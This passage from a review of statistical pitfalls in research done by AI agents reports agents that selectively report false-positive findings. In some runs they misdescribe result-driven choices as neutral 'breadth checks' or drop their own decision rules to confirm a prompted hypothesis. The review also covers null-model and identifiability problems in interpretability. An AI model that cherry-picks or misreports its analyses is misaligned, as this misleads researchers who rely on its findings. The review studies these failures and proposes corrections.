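Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often this freedom leads agents to false positives. They simulated 100 datasets from a trial of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome.

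According to the prompt, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and the agent was welcome to explore. The agent was also told to discuss the alternatives it had considered and the fact that the finding was exploratory. An agent that chose its analysis in advance would get a significant result about 5% of the time.

| Agent | Lead finding significant | Of these, opening gives no concrete reason for doubt | Of these, opening says the finding fails |
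|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 54% |

As the last two columns show, more than half of the Claude models' significant findings opened with a statement that the result did not hold up, for example because it was consistent with chance. Opus reported a significant finding without a concrete warning on about 19% of datasets and Sonnet on about 23%, compared with 62% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 83% for GPT-6-Luna. These rates are still well above 5%.

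The agents' statistical code was sound. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written in a related experiment and ran them on new datasets without effects, and the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The errors therefore came from choosing which analysis to report, and testing that analysis on held-out data would have exposed most of them.

The false positives were not limited to simulated data. The experiment also used data from three published economics studies, with the treatment labels shuffled or invented so that no effect could exist. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding on 97% of 102 such datasets.

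Three of the agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple tests, and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. Only between 7% and 25% of the reports' openings gave the corrected value. The p-value that each agent returned as its result was always uncorrected, so a person or program that collected only those values would have stored the false positives without the corrections.

### Replaying the agent to correct a p-value

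Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that does not need a list of tests. It relies on being able to reset an agent and run it again on different data, which is impossible with a human analyst.

Let $S$ be the event that the agent reports a particular analysis, and let $P$ be the p-value that this analysis gives on a random dataset with no true effect. If the analysis is sound, $P$ is at or below any value $p$ with probability $p$. But the reader sees the analysis only because the agent chose it, and so needs the probability of such a small p-value given that choice. By Bayes' rule,

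$$\Pr(P \le p \mid S) = \Pr(P \le p) \times \frac{\Pr(S \mid P \le p)}{\Pr(S)} = p\lambda$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is how often the agent reports this analysis when the result looks at least this good, divided by how often it reports the analysis overall. If the results do not influence what the agent reports, $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. With a reported $p$ of 0.02 and a $\lambda$ of 2.42, the corrected p-value is $0.02 \times 2.42 = 0.048$, just below the 5% threshold. A $\lambda$ above 2.5 would raise it above the threshold.

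To estimate $\lambda$, the researcher first runs the agent's finished code on many random subsets of the data, which takes little compute, and sorts the subsets by whether the analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the original. The researcher then gives subsets from each group to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and counts how often they choose the same analysis.

The value 2.42 comes from a task in which GPT-6-Luna looked for a link between immigration and public support for welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six survey questions and led with the result for the unemployment question (p = 0.0123). In its log, it called the extra regressions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but it also wrote that it chose the unemployment question for its "clearest negative estimate".

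Fresh copies chose that analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). When there is no effect, only 1.23% of datasets are favourable, so the overall rate of choosing that analysis is $0.0123 \times 0.158 + 0.9877 \times 0.064 \approx 0.065$. Dividing 0.158 by 0.065 gives the multiplier of about 2.42, and the corrected p-value is 0.030. The finding remained significant, although the results had clearly influenced the choice of analysis.

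In the simulations without effects, the median multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.02 into 0.38. The correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, and from 97% to 5.9% on the data from published studies.

The replay test also misses real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues added a true effect on employment that a test specified in advance would detect 79% of the time. The replay test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, while the analyses the agents had chosen detected one 68% of the time when run on new data. Where new data are easy to get, as prompts usually are, testing the chosen analysis on them is simpler and more sensitive than running the replay test, which took 240 agent runs each time here.

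The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and will choose it again reasonably often. In the simulation, 19 of 99 analyses never came up again in 640 replays each. Because the replays start from a fixed prompt, the correction cannot account for a person who rewrites the prompt after every disappointing result.

### Stated beliefs and the choice of analysis

A prompt can also influence an analysis by stating a belief. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, half the agents received a prompt stating one belief, and the other half received a prompt stating the opposite. All the agents were instructed to analyse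 the data rigorously.

Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 for its report. In the first round the two groups got nearly identical results. Their results diverged in later rounds as the groups explored different kinds of model, and the agents' choice of which model to report widened the gap.

In the logs from the immigration question, one agent with an anti-immigration prompt saw a negative estimate and treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent with the opposite prompt saw an almost identical estimate, attributed it to differences between countries, and switched to another model. Estimates tended to be negative when analyses used the number of immigrants living in a country and positive when they used recent arrivals. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of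 using recent arrivals.

The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views on the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

Most of the individual analyses passed review. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports (86%). Human experts checked 40 of the reports, with three experts on each, and a majority of the three passed 31 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis without the 99 others, so they could judge whether it was defensible but could not tell why the agent had picked it.

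Miao and colleagues therefore propose an m-value, which places a reported result among the other analyses that someone could have run on the same data. They have agents with varied beliefs run thousands of analyses and discard those that fail review. If $t$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the rest, then

$$m = 2 \min\{\Pr(T \le t),\ \Pr(T \ge t)\}$$

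A small m-value means that few defensible analyses give a result as extreme as the one reported. For the immigration question, the collection held 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of the analyses that human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random from the collection.

The m-value depends on which agents supply the analyses, since adding agents with more extreme beliefs makes extreme results look ordinary. It also cannot show that a typical result is true, because most of the analyses may share a flaw. It can also miss selection that replaying the agent detects. Gunsilius and colleagues computed an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding, because about 12% of 811 analyses were at least as negative. But replaying the agent had given a multiplier of 2.42, which showed that the result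 influenced the agent's choice.

### Stable estimates, unstable conclusions

The effect of stated beliefs seems to have faded in newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. Sonnet 4.6's results again matched the stated beliefs, but none of the Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna agents reported a significant result in the direction of its belief. Resistance to one kind of pressure is little evidence of resistance to another, since GPT-6-Luna also found "compelling" effects in 98% of empty datasets.

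Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also found largely stable estimates in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT 5.5) 20 times each on the same immigration question, which 73 human teams had already analysed. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Adding a stated anti-immigration belief changed each agent's average effect only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

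A third version of the prompt told the agents to choose the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code's estimates again changed little, and the share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. But Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3.

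Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out the rule for drawing conclusions from the numbers. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule from the run's own plan, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only two conclusions did. Someone who reran the code and compared the numbers would have found little wrong.

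Similarly, in interpretability research, an agent may produce a correct and reproducible table of ablation effects but choose the standard for claiming that a head "detects repeated names" only after seeing the table.

### Selection in automated machine-learning research

The experiments described so far used survey, trial and health data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) comes closer to interpretability because it tested systems that do machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both take a project from planning to a finished paper, and both score candidate experiments and carry the best one forward.

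Luo and colleagues collected sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores. Test data should play no part in choosing a candidate, so the systems' choices should have stayed the same.

After the test scores were reversed, Agent Laboratory selected the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82% to 31.5%. In 49% of trials, it selected the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, which now had the best test score. It had never done so before the reversal. Both systems ran on language models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But the cause is in the design, which gave the scoring step access to the test results, and a newer model in the same design would have the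 same access.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether an AI auditor could spot this kind of selection. Given only the finished paper, the auditor was right 53.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time, but it flagged 27% of the projects without this problem.

### The choices in a circuit study

A researcher looking for the circuit behind the Mary and John task makes at least five choices that could change the answer.

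| Choice | Common options | How it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Sentence templates, names, word order | A head may matter for only one word order |
| Metric | Gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", probability of "Mary", or accuracy | Ablation can halve the gap while "Mary" still wins, so accuracy does not change |
| Ablation type | Replace the output with zero, with its average, or with its value from another prompt | Zero may be far from any normal value and disrupt later layers for unrelated reasons |
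| Threshold | Smallest effect that earns a component a place in the circuit | A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, which usually scores better on faithfulness |
| Seed | Random sample of prompts, or random starting point for training a probe or autoencoder | Components near the threshold move in and out |

With three options for each choice there are $3^5 = 243$ analyses, and an agent could defend any of them.

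The rates above should not be applied to circuit studies, because none of these experiments measured how often agents select among circuit analyses. The 54% to 98% range comes from simulated trials in which agents reported p-values, whereas circuit studies often report effect sizes or faithfulness scores. Some circuit effects, such as the drop in accuracy when Mechanist zeroed a single attention head, are also larger than a search through noise would usually produce.

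The conditions that led to the selection Luo and colleagues found in machine-learning research also apply to interpretability research. The agent has many defensible options, each run takes little compute, and the agent sees the results before deciding what to report.

In circuit studies, the choice of ablation method can also change the result in a way that p-values do not capture. A head may look important under zero ablation but unimportant when the agent replaces its output with an average, and sampling noise may not be the reason. The two methods measure different things, and each would give the same result on new prompts. A held-out test therefore would not reveal that an agent tried both and reported only zero ablation. The report has to show the result under each reasonable method.

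Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, reports an experiment that tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

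### Preregistration and secret trial runs

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan, with the hypothesis, methods and analysis, before collecting the data. Researchers can still explore, but readers can tell a prediction from a pattern someone noticed afterwards.

In Vaccaro's template for studies of AI agents, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the rules for discarding outputs, the main outcome and the result that would count as support. A plan for an interpretability agent would fix the five choices in the table above and the rule that links the numbers to the conclusion. It would also have to name the one analysis that decides the claim, because agents run more analyses than they plan. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many analyses as its plans implied.

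Preregistration works in a clinical trial because the patients' results do not exist when the researcher writes the plan. A language model can be run at any time, so a researcher or an agent can try 50 versions of an experiment on GPT-2 Small, keep the one that works, register its result as a prediction, and run it again. The rerun will succeed because it repeats a known result. Readers can tell from the plan's date that it was written before the reported run, but not whether there were earlier runs.

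In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This helps honest researchers, but outsiders can't check the answer. A complete log kept by a third party would be better evidence, but only if the agent and its user had no other way to run the model. They always have another way when it is a small open model that anyone can download.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to make secret trials much less useful. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the experiment on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model was not yet available at registration, only its developer could have tuned the experiment to it.

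Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the other, the models judged which of two days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, when the later day did about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on each model and looked for those that produced a false effect. On the next model released, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. In their own preregistered test, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

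The false effects that persisted may be due more to the threshold than to the method. In the diary task, a false effect meant choosing the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which coin flips would do about 31% of the time. About a quarter of all usable combinations of model and settings met this threshold. Those that met it on one model met it again on the next 27% of the time, so tuning to the old model gave almost no advantage on the new one. A stricter threshold should let fewer false effects through. The procedure detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model did. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

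In interpretability, researchers can most directly register an analysis before the next model exists when a language model is the measuring instrument, for example when it labels features or scores descriptions. They register the labelling prompt, then run it with the next model. The method also suits general claims about networks, such as the claim that models of a certain kind contain heads that suppress repeated names, because a test on the next such model can prove the claim wrong.

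Testing a future model cannot confirm a claim about one particular network, such as the claim that a certain head in GPT-2 Small copies names. For that kind of claim, the agent has to register its analysis and its rule for success before someone else writes the prompts.

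## Findings that also appear in random networks

A preregistered test on fresh prompts can still mislead if the method would produce an explanation no matter what the network had learned. Researchers can check for this by running the whole method on a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. For a language model, the simplest null model has the same architecture but random weights. If the method also produces an explanation for the null model, its explanation of the trained model needs more support.

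*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from the salmon scan, applies this test to BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. Some directions in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

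A correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations, but it can't fix the result of a larger experiment with probes. The researchers used 1,000 sentences to train sentiment probes on normal BERT and on 100 randomised copies. At every layer, the probe on normal BERT did much better than guessing but not significantly better than the probes on the copies. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The probe's accuracy shows that a review's words reveal its sentiment, which would be true without BERT.

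Training made a clearer difference on other tasks. In BERT's middle layers, probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better on the trained model than on the random copies. The researchers also used the small Pythia-160M model's representations of place names to predict latitude and longitude. The model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers on top of those embeddings lowered the figure to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was much larger than the variation among random copies. The model learns some geography in its layers, but a comparison with guessing would also credit those layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

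### From saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

The problem is older than current language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2018 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a classifier. The maps could still look plausible after researchers randomised the classifier's weights. Other work from 2018 and 2019 found that probes recovered linguistic information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

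Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. They scored automated descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, much as Delphi does. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest.

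Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to about chance. The random networks had therefore scored well because they preserved the structure of the text, with each token still producing a consistent pattern.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens, and this measure did separate trained from random networks. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, while features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. A feature for the word "Paris" could therefore get a high description score in a random network. A feature that responds to capital cities in general would be better evidence of learning, although the spread across tokens is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is.

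Results from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, suggest that the difference between autoencoders trained on real and random networks depends heavily on the measure. Autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B did much better than those trained on a random version of it on most tests that used known concepts, but only slightly better on automated descriptions. On one test of targeted interventions, they did worse. Some of their advantage may also come from the network rather than the autoencoders, since an ordinary probe reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

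In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but restricted the autoencoder's training in three ways. In one version, they froze the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, at its random starting values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the decoder, which holds the features' directions. In the third, the directions could change, but each had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.

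These restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on the standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan. The editing result came from the third version, in which training could still change the directions considerably. With completely frozen directions, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In another autoencoder design, the share of variation reconstructed fell from 85% to 58%. Editing and reconstruction scores therefore reflect some of what training adds. Probing was less sensitive, and at one setting the version with frozen directions matched the fully trained autoencoder at 0.70. The autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features, so the best match to a concept can look good by chance.

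Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many each autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs all reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and do not conclude that autoencoders cannot work.

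### Causal tests on untrained networks

Interventions can produce the same kind of error. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for its internal variables in the network. For the Mary and John task, one variable could record whether the second clause begins with the first name or the second. The researcher trains a map that translates the network's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. The researcher then copies those coordinates from a run on one sentence into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

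In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a flexible non-linear map to reach 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A map this flexible can supply computation that the network lacks. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out sentences, so a held-out test would not have exposed this problem. With linear maps, accuracy approached 100% only once the model was fully trained.

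Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The assumptions include that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that the network solves the task. The proof does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, but their experiments show that this can be done in practice, even for networks that fail the task.

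### Choosing a null model

A finding can pass one null model and fail another, because each answers a different question. The main options in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are:

| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Random layers with the original embeddings | Is the information already in the embeddings? |
| One block of layers reinitialised | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
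| Activations rotated at random | Does the finding depend on particular neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | Do the activations have any relation to the property? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Does the finding appear when the model gains the ability? |

A control with shuffled labels would not have exposed the problem with BERT, because both the normal and the randomised BERT would have passed it. Shuffling breaks the link between reviews and sentiment, so a probe's accuracy on new sentences falls to chance whether or not the network has learned anything.

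Rotating activations preserves the distances and angles between them, so a linear probe works about as well afterwards. Rotation is therefore a poor null model for a probe, but it is useful for testing a claim that a single neuron represents a concept.

The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the Mary and John task at around step 3,000. The most flexible map that Sutter and colleagues tried scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), including those from before the model could do the task. Linear maps became more accurate as the model learned the task, which makes them more credible here.

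Most of these comparisons are cheap. Rotating activations or shuffling labels requires no retraining of the network, and neither does reinitialising a block.

### How many null runs are enough

To get a p-value, the researcher runs the method on the trained network and records a score, $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then runs the same method on $B$ null models, records their scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

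$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If the trained network were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to hold any rank among the $B + 1$ scores, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. With 20 null runs, a finding that beats all of them has a p-value of $1/21 \approx 0.048$. If one null model does as well, the p-value rises to $2/21 \approx 0.095$. With 100 null runs, up to four null models can match the finding before the p-value exceeds 0.05, since $5/101 \approx 0.0495$.

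Testing several claims requires more null runs. If an agent tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies the Bonferroni correction, each layer needs a p-value of $0.05/12 = 1/240$ or less, which requires at least 239 null runs. The agent can avoid the extra runs by repeating its selection on the null models. If it reports the best of 12 layers in the trained network, it should also take the best of 12 in each null model.

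If the agent searched through many prompts, layers and settings but reruns only its final analysis on the random networks, the random networks' scores will be too low for a fair comparison. A fair test would repeat the whole investigation on random networks, which would take at least 20 more agent runs. In those runs, the agent might notice from the nonsensical output that its network is random, and search less hard.

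### When two explanations fit equally well

A result that beats every null model is evidence that training produced something the method can detect. The explanation of that result can still be wrong, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well, a condition called non-identifiability.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a small network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Components $A$ and $B$ each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either component is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$.

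One researcher sets $B$ to zero, sees that the output is still correct, and reports a circuit containing only $A$. Another sets $A$ to zero instead and reports a circuit containing only $B$. Both circuits match the network on the only two possible inputs, so more data cannot show which component produces the output.

A different intervention can tell these circuits apart. Suppose $X$ is 0 and a researcher forces $A$ to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way, so only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

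Many explanations can fit even a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron.

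They also tried the reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that could implement them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but not to one.

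These networks are far smaller than a language model, and nobody can list every circuit in a large network. But Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logical operation. This result differs from the BERT case because the untrained networks actually performed the operation.

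### Two causes and their remedies

Underspecification means that many explanations predict the evidence equally well. It mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting a probe's complexity. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues have a similar problem, and allowing only linear maps removed the perfect scores on random networks.

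Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, like $A$ and $B$ in the example. It mainly affects circuit searches and other causal methods. The remedy is to use a wider range of interventions, such as forcing each component to 1 as well as to 0.

Both remedies have limits. A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, and will miss anything stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. The wider range of interventions worked in the example because the two pathways were known. In a large network, different pathways may matter for different prompts, and a researcher does not know in advance which interventions will separate them.

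### Tests of published circuits

A network with random weights is a weak null model for a circuit, because it cannot do the task and leaves the circuit with nothing to explain. A stricter comparison uses random circuits from the same trained network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, included such comparisons in a set of tests, along with three tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

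- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the network is unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: every connection matters more than connections added to the circuit at random.

The three tests were applied to six circuits from earlier work. Two were synthetic, meaning researchers had written the mechanism into the network by hand.

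| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating earlier text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These circuits still have some value despite the failures. Shi and colleagues found that they were far from random parts of the network. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference, so a smaller circuit would have worked about as well.

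A poor circuit may pass these three tests if the agent uses few prompts, because each test assumes that the circuit is ideal and fails it only if the data provide enough evidence against that. The comparison with random circuits instead requires evidence that the circuit does better than they do, but how hard it is to pass depends on which random circuits the researcher chooses.

### Circuits that change with the settings

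Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search for it. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks. For each, they drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and reran the search on every set.

The Jaccard index between circuits averaged 0.56. This index is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of equal size with this score would have about 72% of their connections in common. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.80.

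Part of the variation comes from the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the average effect. Circuit searches often use a faster approximation of this effect, and with one common version the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The search's cut-off then amplifies these differences.

Settings could matter even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections that disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts, and another gave a circuit of 10 connections that disagreed on 20%. The two circuits shared only three connections, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. An agent that looked only at the disagreement rates would have had almost no reason to prefer one circuit to the other.

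The study reports an even lower overlap, 0.071, for the Mary and John task in the same model. That figure is less informative because every circuit compared failed to match the full model's output on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so the low overlap doesn't show that several good circuits exist.

Unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because noise from a small sample or a rough approximation would also make circuits vary. More prompts or exact calculations could reduce that noise, but they would not resolve true non-identifiability, as the example with $A$ and $B$ shows.

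### Reporting the explanations that survive

An agent that stops at the first explanation that fits well could report any of the 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network, depending on where its search leads. Testing on held-out inputs would not reveal the others, because all 85 give the right answer. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built considers three to five hypotheses for each component, which is better than one but far fewer than the 536 interpretations of a typical XOR circuit. The chosen explanation may also depend on a software library's default settings, which the agent may never have compared with the alternatives.

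*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers report every explanation that the evidence has not ruled out. For the network with two pathways, the first experiments support the claim that either $A$ or $B$ is sufficient, but not the claim that $A$ carries the signal. After the additional interventions, the researcher can report that the network uses both.

An agent can't list every candidate circuit in a language model, but it can approximate the list by repeating the search with resampled prompts and several reasonable settings. It can then report how often each connection appears and look for an intervention for which the remaining circuits predict different results. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, well above the 0.56 average they found.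 Meeting this threshold would not rule out a different circuit that the same search method always misses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that its proposal to give a set of explanations is compatible with mechanistic realism, the view that a network implements one particular algorithm. Realists might object that a set gives up on finding the true algorithm, but even if there is one, a researcher can claim to have found it only when the evidence rules out the others. Until then, the set shows which explanations the evidence has not ruled out.

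Other researchers would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit. The paper treats simplicity as a legitimate way to narrow the options, but reports that many incompatible circuits can remain after a researcher selects for faithfulness and small size. In the two-pathway network, the circuit containing only $A$ is as simple as the one containing only $B$, and swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged. Preferring the smallest circuit would also rule out the one containing both components, the only circuit that predicts the results of all the interventions.

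A third view is that an explanation only needs to be useful. Someone who only wants to predict the network's output could use any of the 85 XOR circuits. The paper largely agrees but argues that usefulness must also be judged against a null model. If a probe on BERT sorts film reviews correctly, and a probe on a random network does just as well, the BERT probe may be useful, but its accuracy is little evidence of what BERT has learned.

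## Localization claims and causal tests

Suppose an agent reports that an attention head in GPT-2 Small "tracks repeated names". This is a localization claim because it assigns a function to a particular part of the model. The claim can mean at least four things.

| Claim about the head | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It responds during the task | Its activity changes when a name repeats | The change may be a by-product |
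| A researcher can read the information from it | A probe on its output predicts which name repeats | Later layers may ignore the information |
| The behaviour depends on it | Ablating or patching it changes the answer | The head may do something general that many tasks need |
| It performs the stated operation | Interventions change the answer as that operation predicts, where rival operations predict something else | An untested rival may make the same predictions |

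Readers can't tell from a short label which of these claims the agent has tested. If the agent calls something a "previous-token head" because of its attention pattern alone, it has tested only how the head responds. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of localization methods, recommends choosing candidates with measures that take little compute, such as activation size, and using interventions to support firmer claims about mechanism.

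### Functional localizers

In neuroscience, finding the same brain region in two people is difficult because its exact position varies. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* explains that averaging scans across people can therefore blur neighbouring regions together. A functional localizer is a separate scan that finds the region in each person, so that the researcher can then measure how it responds in the main experiment.

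For example, *No Evidence for Automatic Remapping of Stimulus Features or Location* identified the fusiform face area using scans independent of the main experiment, so choosing the region did not inflate the later result. During these scans, participants saw blocks of 24 pictures of faces or houses, each shown for half a second. The researchers defined the area as the part of the fusiform gyrus that responded more to faces than to houses.

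Two papers in 2006 disputed how useful localizers are. In *A Critique of Functional Localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argued that a well-designed main experiment often makes a separate localizer scan unnecessary. If volunteers see faces and houses, and attend to half of each, comparing the responses to faces and houses locates the region that responds more to faces. The same data can show whether attention changes that difference, and in a balanced design the two comparisons are independent. They also warned that a region's response can depend on the task, and that averaging over a region can hide differences within it.

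Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher defended the use of localizers in *Divide and Conquer*. A localizer lets researchers name a region before they test it and compare the same region across people and studies. It also reduces the number of tests. A search of the whole brain requires more than 100,000, according to *Introducing Alternative-Based Thresholding for Defining Functional Regions of Interest in fMRI*. Researchers who use a localizer can still search the rest of the brain.

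Later work supports some of the concerns. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (*Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, 2009) scanned 45 volunteers and measured how much the regions from two localizer scans overlapped. The overlap depended on the threshold for including a voxel, and lenient thresholds gave the most consistent regions. *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* adds that the choice of threshold is arbitrary and that some functions, such as colour vision, have no single region.

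An agent that finds attention heads with one set of prompts and studies them with another is using a localizer. Individual differences are a problem only if the agent compares models, but a head it finds may still behave differently in another task. Even a perfect localizer shows only where a response occurs, not what that region does.

### Reverse inference

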